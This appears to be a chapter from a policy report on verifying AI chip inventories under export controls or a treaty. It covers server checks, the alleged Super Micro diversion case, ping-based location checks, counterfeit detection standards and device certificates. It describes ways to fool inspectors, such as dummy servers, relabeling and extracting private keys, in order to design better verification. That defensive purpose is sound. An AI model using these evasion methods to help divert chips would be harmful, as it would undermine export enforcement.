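| Check | Is it present? | Is it real? | Is it the listed unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
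| Counting servers | Yes for the server, no for the accelerators inside | No | No |
| Reading outside labels | Yes for the server, no for the accelerators inside | No | Only if nobody has moved the labels |
| Weighing | Reveals an empty case | Not if the operator has added ballast | No |
| Opening the server | Yes | Reveals crude replicas | Only if the labels inside are genuine |
| Switching it on | Yes, if the accelerators work | Yes | Usually, from serial numbers stored in the chips |

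Counting the servers is quick, but an operator can defeat it with empty cases. Reading the outside labels takes longer, a little over four hours for all 500 servers at 30 seconds each. It reveals numbers that are not on the list or that appear twice. However, the label may be only a sticker, which an operator can move from a real server to something else.

Weighing suits boxed servers, since inspectors can put the whole box on a scale. It's much less convenient for a server in a rack, which someone has to disconnect and lift out. It is also a poor way to find a single missing accelerator. If a server weighs 130 kilograms and each accelerator weighs 3, removing one reduces the weight by only about 2 percent, and an operator can make up the difference with a piece of metal.

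Opening a server shows whether all eight accelerator positions are full. In a common H100 server, large heatsinks sit on top of the accelerators, so the inspector mostly sees the heatsinks. A dead chip looks the same as a working one, and a block of metal under a real heatsink might too. Staff would also normally have to shut down a running server before opening it, and an operator with paying customers will object to that.

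Switching the server on is the hardest of the five checks to fake. Inspectors should start it with their own software, because the operator could alter its own software to display whatever the list requires. They would then read the serial numbers stored electronically in the accelerators and give each accelerator a short calculation to run. They should also disconnect the server from the network, because otherwise a machine elsewhere could do the calculation and send back the answer. A replica with no working electronics would fail immediately.

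This check takes time, because a boxed server needs unpacking, a suitable power supply and cooling before anyone can start it. If that takes an hour, a team with one test bench could check perhaps eight servers a day. Genuine accelerators that have broken down will also fail the check. A chip that starts and calculates correctly may still be a cheaper model than the one declared, and detecting that takes further tests.

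Inspectors could combine the checks as in the nested plan for plutonium cans. They would count all 500 servers, read the labels of a random sample, and switch on a random part of that sample. But if an operator can make replicas with convincing labels, only the servers that inspectors switch on help detect the replicas.

### The server-diversion case

US prosecutors allege that smugglers used convincingly labelled replicas on a large scale. In March 2026, they charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the company's board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, the contractor,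 whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

Prosecutors allege in the Department of Justice press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction and posed as the servers' final user. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States, and they often reached the buyer through Taiwan. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China, for which nobody had the required license. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

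These sums could buy thousands of servers. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes another alleged smuggling case, in which a buyer ordered 750 servers for $170 million, or about $227,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 2,250 servers and $2.5 billion about 11,000. An FBI official quoted in the press release mentioned only "hundreds of servers", which is hard to reconcile with the sums unless each server cost far more.

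According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say the buyer was already the manufacturer's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024. Its growth apparently worried the manufacturer's compliance staff. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports that the staff put shipments on hold and began audits, and that Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds and weaken the audits. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with the buyer's executives to manage the auditors' access, and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-center space for its orders.

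The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working physical replicas, where the buyer claimed to be storing its purchases, to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. The Department of Justice published photographs of some of the replicas, which it says stood in a rented warehouse in connection with the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Scannell, in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports that Sun allegedly supplied photographs and videos of the staged servers to one auditor, who was elsewhere enjoying entertainment paid for by the buyer.

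The US Department of Commerce carried out its own inspection in December 2025. Before the inspection, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same replicas at a warehouse, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, and repacked the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men at work. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), prosecutors also accuse Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. The Department of Justice describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer was deceived.

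Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left the company's board, and Chang has not appeared in court, so the claims about them remain allegations. Super Micro is not a defendant, and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

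### Labels and dummy fuel

If the allegations are accurate, a larger sample would not have helped an auditor who relied on labels. When every server in a warehouse is a replica, any server the auditor picks is defective, but its sticker still matches the list. Switching on one server would have exposed the replicas. Even if only half the servers were replicas, a random sample of seven would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one replica.

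A matching label does not prove that a particular accelerator is inside an item, so inspectors have to test that. Labels are still useful for drawing a random sample and for noticing when the same number appears at two sites.

How the items and the inspector are chosen matters as much as the test. A buyer who manages access can steer the auditor toward the few real servers. An auditor who accepts photographs from the buyer has not made an independent check. Advance notice also helps a buyer who cheats. If relabeling and repacking a replica takes ten minutes, two people would need more than 80 hours to prepare 1,000. An inspector who arrived within a day of announcing the visit would leave them far too little time, unless they had prepared the replicas earlier.

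The IAEA faces a similar problem with dummy fuel assemblies, so its inspectors check identification numbers and also look for a physical property that a dummy is unlikely to have, such as the glow of spent fuel in water.

For an accelerator, the closest equivalent to the glow of spent fuel is the ability to compute. Spent fuel is easier to check in one respect, because it gives off radiation all the time, while inspectors can see an accelerator compute only after the operator supplies power and cooling, and probably staff.

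In return, the ability to compute is expensive to fake. A shell with good stickers might cost $2,000, less than 1 percent of the $227,000 price above, so a smuggler can afford thousands of them. To pass a test that only a working accelerator can pass, the smuggler has to leave one behind. It could be a cheaper model, but leaving it would still remove part of the profit, and a demanding enough test would remove most of the profit.

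### Checks on exported chips

The December 2025 inspection was a post-shipment verification, a visit to a foreign buyer to confirm that exported goods are where they should be. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, makes such visits as part of its overseas end-use checks. These visits are the closest existing practice to the inspections researchers have proposed for AI chips, but their purpose differs from that of IAEA inspections.

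In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says that BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks. It aims to find and disrupt large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible. The IAEA, by contrast, plans its samples to give a stated chance of detecting the loss of a stated amount.

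US indictments and investigative journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. Companies' own paperwork checks have also stopped some orders, and the government says one company's compliance controls stopped the order for 750 servers. But Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise warns that such estimates are very uncertain because they are based on detected schemes.

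The US government is expanding enforcement. Gerut reported in May 2026 that Congress had approved an additional $44 million for BIS to combat illicit technology exports, and had provided for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. The administration has requested 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which would double the export control workforce. More staff could make more visits, but if they examined only labels and boxes, they could still miss a warehouse carefully stocked with dummy servers.

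Manufacturers also carry out checks. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require neoclouds (cloud providers that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which customers use to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits. NVIDIA introduced the software in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is less than a quarter of the smuggling estimate, but the new requirement should increase coverage.

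In a statement, NVIDIA committed to "continue conducting post-shipment verifications at customer sites" so that products stay where the rules permit. Stanciuc (2026) also reported this commitment in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*. NVIDIA's brief description of the checks does not include how many sites its staff visit, or whether they open servers or switch them on.

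A requirement for cloud providers might not have applied to the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case. The buyer's servers were supposedly in storage, and software cannot report from a server that is switched off, so the buyer would have had an innocent explanation for the missing reports, at least for a while. A rule would need to limit how long chips can go without reporting before someone has to show them to an inspector.

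### Location evidence

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five ways to establish where a chip is: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which works out a position from satellite or network signals. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and one kind of geolocation, ping-based location verification, currently meet all four criteria. The others fall short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. The result for video inspections is consistent with the allegation about Sun's videos.

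In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Singapore and Beijing are about 4,500 kilometers apart, so a round trip between them takes at least 30 milliseconds. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometers away and cannot be in Beijing.

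An operator can delay a chip's reply to a server but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one may only mean that the network is congested. The method gives only a maximum distance from the server, so inspectors could not use it to tell one building from the next. A 5-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi, for example, would be consistent with a chip in southern China. The method also depends on the reply coming from the chip itself, which requires a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine.

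The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification in any of them. This makes sense, since a server can ping thousands of chips every day and inspectors have to travel to each site. But the simulations tested only how well each method finds chips that have left their permitted location, which is one part of checking a declared inventory. Feldgoise says that ping-based verification has serious limitations and recommends supplementing it with physical inspections, especially to follow up on leads.

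NVIDIA does not explain in its announcement how Fleet Intelligence establishes a GPU's location, so it is hard to judge whether the tool would meet CSET's criterion for security. Security matters here because the customer, who may be smuggling the GPUs, controls the machines the software runs on.

If the chips' keys are secure, remote evidence could replace many of the routine visits that confirm working chips are still in the right country. It could be better than reading labels, because a key inside a chip is much harder to move than a sticker. It cannot replace inspecting chips that are broken, in storage or disconnected from the network, and it gives no information about chips that nobody has registered.

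Inspectors could therefore combine the two kinds of check. Suppose 3,900 of the 4,000 accelerators at the 500-server site reply from the right area and 100 do not. Inspectors could ask to see all 100 silent ones and switch on a random sample of the others in case someone had copied the keys. If the operator said the silent accelerators were boxed in a storeroom, the inspectors would have to open the boxes and connect the servers to power.

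## Identifying accelerator models and detecting remarked or counterfeit chips

Inspectors can check that a working accelerator is the declared model by examining the board, then the markings on the chip, then the memory and silicon inside. These checks distinguish most designs, but they fail for several models with very different export histories, because NVIDIA makes them from the same silicon and disables parts of it.

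### Board, package and die

An inspector can identify some models just by opening the server. NVIDIA sells the H100 as a flat module (SXM5), which mounts on a baseboard with three or seven others, and as a card for an ordinary PCIe expansion slot. On a set of ten applications, the card delivers 65 percent of the module's performance and draws half the power. An operator who declared modules but owned cards would have about a third less computing power than declared. AMD's MI300X and MI325X modules use a different format that doesn't fit NVIDIA's baseboard.

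The board and the chip package also carry part numbers and production codes. To read those on the package, someone has to remove the heat sink, the metal block that cools the chip. On an H100 module, this exposes the die (the piece of silicon with the processor's circuits) and the stacks of memory chips beside it.

Counting memory stacks may not distinguish an H100 from the newer H200. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says the H100 has five stacks and the H200 has six, and NVIDIA also lists five for the H100. But *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced*, a 2022 AnandTech article, describes the H100 as having six 16-gigabyte stacks with one disabled, which leaves 80 gigabytes. The accounts agree if NVIDIA counts only the working stacks, and in that case an inspector would see six on both models.

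Stacks can also hold different amounts of memory. Those in NVIDIA's B200 have eight layers, according to the Institute for Progress. A manufacturer can add capacity by adding layers instead of stacks, and an inspector looking down at the package would still see the same number of stacks.

Die size, too, distinguishes some models better than others. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, and that of its predecessor, the A100, measures 826. If both were square, their sides would differ by about 0.2 millimeters. Counting dies works better when the models have different numbers of them. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell B30A being prepped for China* reports that NVIDIA's B300 has two large processor dies, while the planned B30A would have one, with half the computing power and half the memory. Huawei's Ascend 910C also has two processor dies, and the earlier 910B has one. An X-ray or a look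 at the bare package should distinguish the B300 from the B30A and the 910C from the 910B.

### Models that share a die

NVIDIA's H100, H800, H200 and H20 all use a die with the design name GH100. The table compares their usual versions.

| Model | Active processing blocks, out of 144 | Memory | Speed of links to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 module | 132 | 80 GB | 900 GB per second |
| H100 card | 114 | 80 GB | 600 GB per second |
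| H800 module | 132 | 80 GB | 400 GB per second |
| H200 module | 132 | 141 GB | 900 GB per second |
| H20 module | 78 | 96 GB | 900 GB per second |

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes them as basically identical to the restricted chips, apart from slower data links and, in the H800, slower 64-bit arithmetic. AI training has little need for the 64-bit arithmetic required by scientific simulations.

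The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 model, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes the effect of the slower links. DeepSeek fitted each server with eight fast network cards to make up part of the lost capacity. During training, it also avoided a method that splits individual calculations across several chips, because that method needs fast links.

The scoring formula in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives an H800 and an H100 the same score, 15,824, because it ignores the links between chips. An operator who replaced one with the other would still have a correct total. Whether this counts as a defect depends on whether the agreement limits computing speed, links or both.

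The H200 differs from the H100 in its memory. An operator who declared H200s as H100s would hide 61 gigabytes of memory per chip, or 488 gigabytes in an eight-chip server. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), which tested the two models side by side, found them very similar in other respects. It lists a memory bandwidth of 2.41 terabytes per second for its H100s and 4.89 for its H200s. NVIDIA gives 3 terabytes per second for the H100 module, so the test cluster probably had another version of the H100. A declaration should include the full part number, because the name "H100" covers products with different memory.

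An inspector who chose the wrong test could mistake an H20 for a slightly slow H100, or for something better. The H20 has 59 percent as many active blocks as an H100 module, but its rated speed for 16-bit AI arithmetic is about 148 trillion operations per second, only 15 percent of the H100's. On a general computing benchmark, Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* puts it just 28 percent behind the fastest H100s. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that it was more than 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models, which is plausible because generating text often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic.

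Opening the package would not show inspectors which model a chip is, because a photograph of any GH100 die shows all 144 processing blocks, whether or not they are enabled. A manufacturer can disable blocks permanently by blowing fuses in the chip, or it can set limits in the firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. Inspectors would need to know which method the manufacturer used for each feature, since an operator might be able to reverse a firmware limit.

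AMD's MI300X and MI325X raise the same problem. They have the same number of computing units and differ mainly in memory, with 192 gigabytes in the MI300X and 256 in the MI325X. NVIDIA's newer B200 and B300 both have two dies, but according to TweakTown, the B300 has 50 percent more memory and performance. These differences can decide whether a sale is legal. Since January 2026, the United States has allowed exports of the H200 and MI325X to China case by case, but President Trump refused to let NVIDIA sell the B30A there.

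### Types of counterfeit

Much of the practical knowledge about fake chips comes from military purchasing. A US Senate committee found more than 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in military systems in 2012, including mission computers for fighter jets, according to *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026). The same year, the US Government Accountability Office bought military-grade parts online and had them tested. Its report, *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), found that online platforms offered suspected counterfeits, but the sample was not designed to show how common counterfeits were.

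The US defense purchasing rules, as quoted by I-Connect007, define counterfeits broadly to include used parts presented as new and parts with a false grade or serial number. Azarian (2022), who chaired the committee behind the main American test standard, lists seven types in *SAE AS6171*: recycled, remarked, overproduced, out-of-specification, cloned and tampered parts, and parts with forged documents.

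A buyer worries about all of these, mostly because the parts might fail. An inspector checking a declared inventory has different priorities.

The most important case is the **remarked chip**, whose markings have been changed so that it passes for another model, grade or date. The counterfeiter sands or dissolves the old marking, often recoats the surface, and prints a false marking. To disguise an accelerator in a module, an operator might also have to change the labels on the board and the model name in the firmware.

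**Recycled chips** come from discarded equipment. Someone heats an old board until the solder melts, removes the chip, cleans it and sells it as new. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes them as a growing threat, with shorter lives and declining performance. Recycling doesn't change a chip's model, so inspectors would have no reason to object to a used H100 unless its history showed that it belonged at another site.

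**Out-of-specification chips** are chips that the manufacturer rejected. One example could be a GH100 die that has too many faulty blocks to qualify as an H100, but that someone presents as one. It would have the right design and genuine markings, but not the declared performance.

**Overproduced chips** are extra copies that a contractor makes without permission. They could be the most serious problem for an agreement that limits the number of chips, because they work perfectly and don't appear in any sales records. A laboratory test might find nothing wrong with them, so inspectors would have to find them by comparing factory output with the chips the manufacturer registered.

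**Clones** are chips that one manufacturer makes by copying another's design. They are a danger among simpler parts but seem unlikely for an H100, which has 80 billion transistors and is made on one of the world's most advanced production lines. A state that could copy it would probably prefer to use the copies itself.

### Laboratory tests

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes two relevant standards. *AS5553E Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2025) is for organizations that want to avoid buying counterfeit parts, and *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) is for laboratories that examine parts of uncertain origin.

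A laboratory following AS6171 chooses its tests according to risk, which depends on how likely the part is to be counterfeit, based partly on the supplier, and how much harm a failure would cause. The standard lists 69 defects that can indicate counterfeiting, such as traces of an earlier marking or a missing connection inside the package. PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist from a body that accredits laboratories, adds that the cheapest and most effective tests should come first.

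The sampling rules form a zero acceptance plan, which would be familiar to IAEA planners. Most of the tests cover only a sample of each lot, and testing halts if the sample contains a single counterfeit. The customer then decides whether to stop there, draw a larger sample or test everything.

The main tests, in rough order of how much they disturb the chip, are these:

- **Visual inspection.** An examiner looks at the part under magnification, weighs it, measures it and looks for sanding marks or a second coating. Rubbing the surface with a solvent may remove a false coating or printed marking. Engraved markings have to be judged by eye, so a good picture of a genuine chip helps.
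- **X-ray fluorescence.** X-rays make the atoms near the surface give off X-rays of their own, with energies that differ from element to element. The result shows whether the contacts and coatings contain the right metals.
- **X-ray imaging.** This shows the number, size and position of the dies and the larger connections. It would expose a package with one die instead of two, but not an inactive block.
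- **Acoustic microscopy.** The equipment sends ultrasound into the part and builds a picture from the echoes. SAE International's *AS6171/6 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Acoustic Microscopy* (2016) explains that it can find cracks, voids and layers that have come apart, which may indicate earlier use.
- **Electrical tests.** The laboratory connects the part to a tester and compares its currents, voltages and timing with the published limits.
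- **Opening the package.** An examiner removes the covering and checks the die's layout and the manufacturer's marks on it. This can be conclusive about the design, but it usually destroys the chip.

The visual methods in SAE International's *AS6171/2A Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2017) focus on individual components and multi-chip modules. Laboratories may need additional criteria for other types of part. A complete accelerator board is an assembly of many components, and Azarian listed a separate method for assemblies as still in development in 2022.

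These tests take several hours per part, according to *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (2018), a University of Florida lecture on the standards. At three hours each, a sample of 88 chips would occupy one laboratory bench for 33 eight-hour days. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most thorough methods take days or weeks per device.

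### Error rates

Laboratories often disagree about the same parts. In a round-robin exercise, several laboratories test the same components and the organizers compare the results. Foster (2022), of the US Defense Logistics Agency, reported that error rates in past exercises typically exceeded 10 percent and reached 64 percent, counting both genuine parts that failed and counterfeits that passed. Laboratories with high staff turnover were less accurate, and results improved from year to year when laboratories received feedback.

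If a laboratory wrongly rejected 10 percent of genuine chips, it would reject about nine in a sample of 88 genuine chips, and the chance that all 88 passed would be less than 0.01 percent. Honest operators would nearly always fail a zero-acceptance plan, so inspectors would need a more accurate second test before they called a chip defective.

A blind study at the University of Maryland, described in Richman (2022), provides more encouraging evidence. The researchers gave laboratories authentic and counterfeit versions of eleven parts, five of which went through the AS6171 tests. The laboratories reported substantially different defects, but the standard methods did find remarked, recycled and cloned parts when the laboratories followed them properly. Visual inspection, which is among the cheapest tests, was particularly effective.

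*Analysis of Standards-Based Counterfeit Microelectronics Detection Methods* (Richman, Azarian and colleagues, 2025) also found the standard methods effective against remarked and cloned parts. However, two of the cloned part numbers had few defects, and a counterfeiter could have corrected all of them. The methods might then have missed the clones.

Each defect in a counterfeit chip gives the laboratory another chance to catch it. For moderate risk, AS6171 sets a target confidence of 65 percent, averaged across the relevant defects. If a fake had three defects and the laboratory had an independent 65 percent chance of noticing each, it would catch the fake 96 percent of the time. If the counterfeiter corrected two of them, the chance would fall to 65 percent. If all three were corrected, testing more samples of the same fake would not help, because the laboratory would miss every one.

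Automated detectors have similar limits. *FedEDAuth* (2026) cites one that reached 83 percent accuracy. Suppose it were equally accurate on genuine and counterfeit chips, and an inspector used it on 1,000 chips, 10 of them counterfeit. It would flag about 8 of the counterfeits and 168 genuine chips. Fewer than one in twenty of the flagged chips would be counterfeit, so the inspector could use the detector only to choose chips for closer examination.

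All these results concern ordinary electronic parts, so the error rates for accelerators could be quite different. Accelerators are more complicated, but an inspectorate could train its staff on perhaps a dozen packages, whereas a military laboratory has to recognize thousands.

### Chips in a running server

Most of the laboratory methods are designed for loose chips. In a data center, the chip is soldered to a board and covered by a heat sink. The table lists what inspectors could do there, as inferred from how the tests and the servers work.

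| Method | With the server running | With the server off and open |
|---|---|---|
| Board format and labels | Only what is visible from outside | Yes |
| Package markings and solvent tests | No | Only after removing the heat sink |
| X-ray fluorescence | No | Some exposed parts of the board |
| X-ray imaging | No | Better with the module out of the server |
| Acoustic microscopy | No | No, needs a laboratory |
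| Full electrical tests | No | No, needs special equipment |
| Opening the package | No | No, destroys the chip |
| Electronic identity | Yes | No, needs power |
| Pattern of power use | Possibly | No, needs power |

Removing a heat sink is possible but unpopular, because a technician must replace the material that conducts heat from the chip before restarting the server, and a mistake could damage an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars. Inspectors could do this for a few chips, but not realistically for hundreds.

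Measuring power use is a more promising way to examine chips in place. A chip's power draw varies slightly with the operation it performs, so a fixed program produces a characteristic trace. Thummala and colleagues trained a model on traces from genuine microcontrollers, the small processors in everyday devices, to flag unusual ones. They propose the method as a middle level between simple functional checks and laboratory analysis, much like neutron counting in nuclear inspections. In *Degradation Assessment of Microelectronic Devices Using Side-Channel Power Modulation Analysis*, Richman (2026) likewise presents power measurements as a faster way to screen parts than the standard tests.

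An accelerator draws hundreds of watts and has thousands of circuits working at once, so results from microcontrollers may not carry over. An H20 would probably produce a different trace from an H100 because it has fewer active blocks. An H800 might produce the same trace as an H100 unless the program used the links between chips. An operator could also change the trace by limiting the chip's power, so inspectors would have to control the chip's settings during the test.

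### Model names and certificates

For the shared-die models, the most practical evidence is electronic. The simplest is the model name, which software can read from the chip in seconds. The name would distinguish an H100 from an H800 if the operator were honest, but it is stored information that can be changed. Sellers of consumer graphics cards have rewritten the firmware on old cards to report a newer model. This is harder with NVIDIA's recent chips, which are supposed to accept only firmware with NVIDIA's digital signature. Inspectors would also need to read the name with their own software, as they would when switching on a stored server.

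A device certificate is much stronger evidence. It relies on a pair of mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret inside the chip and a public key that anyone may see. The check has four steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip a private key and signs a certificate that links the matching public key to that chip.
2. During the inspection, the inspector sends the chip a new random number.
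3. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the result.
4. The inspector uses the public key to check the chip's signature, then checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate.

NVIDIA presents the H100 as the first GPU with built-in confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from other software and from the owner of the machine. The H100 has a private key and a certificate from NVIDIA so that customers can check that the chip is genuine before sending it their data. Inspectors could use the same feature to check a chip's identity, with a new random number in each request to prevent the operator from replaying an old answer.

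The check proves that something with the right private key responded. It identifies the model only if the certificate names the model as sold, not just the GH100 design, or if the manufacturer reliably records which certificate went with which product. It also doesn't confirm that a firmware limit is still in place, so the H800 could remain a problem.

An operator could defeat the check by extracting the private key. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* lists several tools for attacking a chip, including tiny electrical probes, laser pulses that cause errors, and ion beams that can alter circuits. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

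Even so, the operator would have to extract a different key for each diverted chip, so replacing 100 H100s with substitutes that carry their identities would take 100 keys. If the operator copied one key into all the substitutes, inspectors who compared the answers would see the same certificate 100 times. Stealing the manufacturer's signing key would be much worse, because the thief could then issue any number of valid certificates.

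Inspectors must also trust the manufacturer not to issue false certificates, which could be difficult in an agreement between rivals. Chinese inspectors in an American data center would depend on NVIDIA, and American inspectors in a Chinese one might depend on Huawei. Either government could press its company to certify a chip under a false model name. As a partial remedy, the manufacturer could give all parties a complete list of certificates as chips leave the factory, so that it could not secretly add or change entries later. International inspectors at the factory could compare the list with the number of chips produced.

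### Fingerprints and reference chips

Manufacturing variation can give a chip an identity without anyone assigning one, because no two dies are exactly alike, even when they come from the same production line. A physically unclonable function is a circuit that turns these small differences into a number. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* describes a version with memory cells that can settle into one of two states. Before anyone stores data in them, slight differences in the silicon push each cell toward 0 or 1, and the pattern across many cells serves as the chip's fingerprint.

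A chip's fingerprint varies slightly between readings, so inspectors would need a threshold, as they do for plutonium measurements. If the fingerprint has 256 bits and each bit has a 5 percent chance of changing between readings, two readings of the same chip would differ in about 13 bits. Readings of two different chips would differ in about 128 bits, because each bit would match half the time by chance. If inspectors accepted up to 64 differences, they would almost never reject the right chip or accept the wrong one.

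A fingerprint shows only that a chip is the one registered earlier. If an official registered an H20 as an H100, the fingerprint would still match at every later inspection. The circuit must also be designed into the chip and accessible to inspectors, so they cannot add one to accelerators already in use. External measurements might work instead. In the Maryland study, power and similar signals distinguished authentic parts from counterfeits, and cameras correctly recognized parts the researchers had registered. Richman considered both approaches promising but in need of further development.

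| Evidence | What it establishes | Whom the inspector must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reported model name | The name stored in the chip or its software | The operator, unless inspectors control the software and can rely on the firmware |
| Signed certificate | Something with a certified private key answered | The manufacturer, and the chip's protection of the key |
| Fingerprint | It is the same chip as before | Whoever registered the chip |

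Most of the physical tests also require comparison with a chip of known origin, which engineers call a golden sample. An X-ray is hard to interpret if the examiner does not know what the inside of a genuine package looks like. Thummala and colleagues note that without a trusted baseline, such judgments become subjective and prone to error. Electrical measurements vary among genuine chips, and an old genuine chip can resemble a counterfeit. Inspectors would therefore need several reference chips of each model, including used ones, to learn how much variation is normal.

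*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* ran each benchmark 50 times on each of 16 GPUs, which produced 800 measurements for every power setting. An inspectorate would need a similar test program for each accelerator model and would have to repeat some of it when the manufacturer changed the memory or firmware.

Laboratories that have no authentic sample can compare a part with its published specification or with the rest of the lot. Comparison within the lot is risky for a chip inspection, because if an operator had replaced every H100 at a site with the same cheaper model, all the chips would match. For the same reason, the operator should not supply the reference chips. Inspectors could pick them at random at the factory and keep them under seal, just as nuclear laboratories keep standards of known content for calibrating their instruments.

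SAE International states in AS6171 that "No amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic". Tests can find signs of counterfeiting, but proof of authenticity requires an unbroken record of who has held the part since it left the manufacturer. An agreement could require such a record for new accelerators, but millions of older ones have already passed through distributors, server makers and previous owners without one.

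For those chips, the first inspection would have to serve as the baseline. Inspectors could read the certificates, photograph the boards, record power traces and attach seals, then look for changes on later visits. Any substitute they missed the first time would enter the official record as genuine, which is a good reason to do the most thorough tests then.

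## Misreported specifications and performance measurement

Once inspectors know a chip's model, they can look up its published specification. They may still need to measure the chip's performance, because the operator may have declared a different figure or set the chip to run below full speed, and some published figures are ambiguous.

### Figures that matter to an agreement

US export rules give the most detailed existing example of what a chip declaration could contain. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter who wants case-by-case review for sales to China has to state five specifications:

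- arithmetic speed, expressed as "total processing performance" (TPP)
- memory capacity
- memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor reads and writes its memory
- interconnect bandwidth, the speed of the links to other chips
- peak power consumption at full arithmetic speed

The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also explain any change in the specifications since the model's launch or an earlier shipment.

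TPP, the score used in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) specifies that the speed is a theoretical peak, and that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. The H100's TPP of 15,824 comes from 132 processing blocks, each doing 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers at 1.83 billion cycles per second.

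*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, mentions total operations and operations per second as units an agreement could use instead of TPP. With a limit on total operations, inspectors would multiply each chip's declared speed by its running time, so declaring speeds 20 percent too low would make the total 20 percent too low.

Link speed could have its own limit. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. The connection could carry generated text, but not the much larger exchanges of data that training needs. An operator who understated the connection's speed might be able to train a model across several such groups.

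*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chip makers report technical specifications to an international registry, backed by audits and by fines or export bans for misreporting. The auditors would compare the registry with factory logs, shipping documents and purchase records. They would probably notice discrepancies, but not a false chip speed that was repeated in every document.

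### Ambiguous figures

A declared figure can mislead even when the operator has a source for it. Speeds for "sparse" arithmetic are a common example. NVIDIA's chips can work twice as fast when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern, because the hardware skips them. Most training uses ordinary "dense" arithmetic, which doesn't get this speedup.

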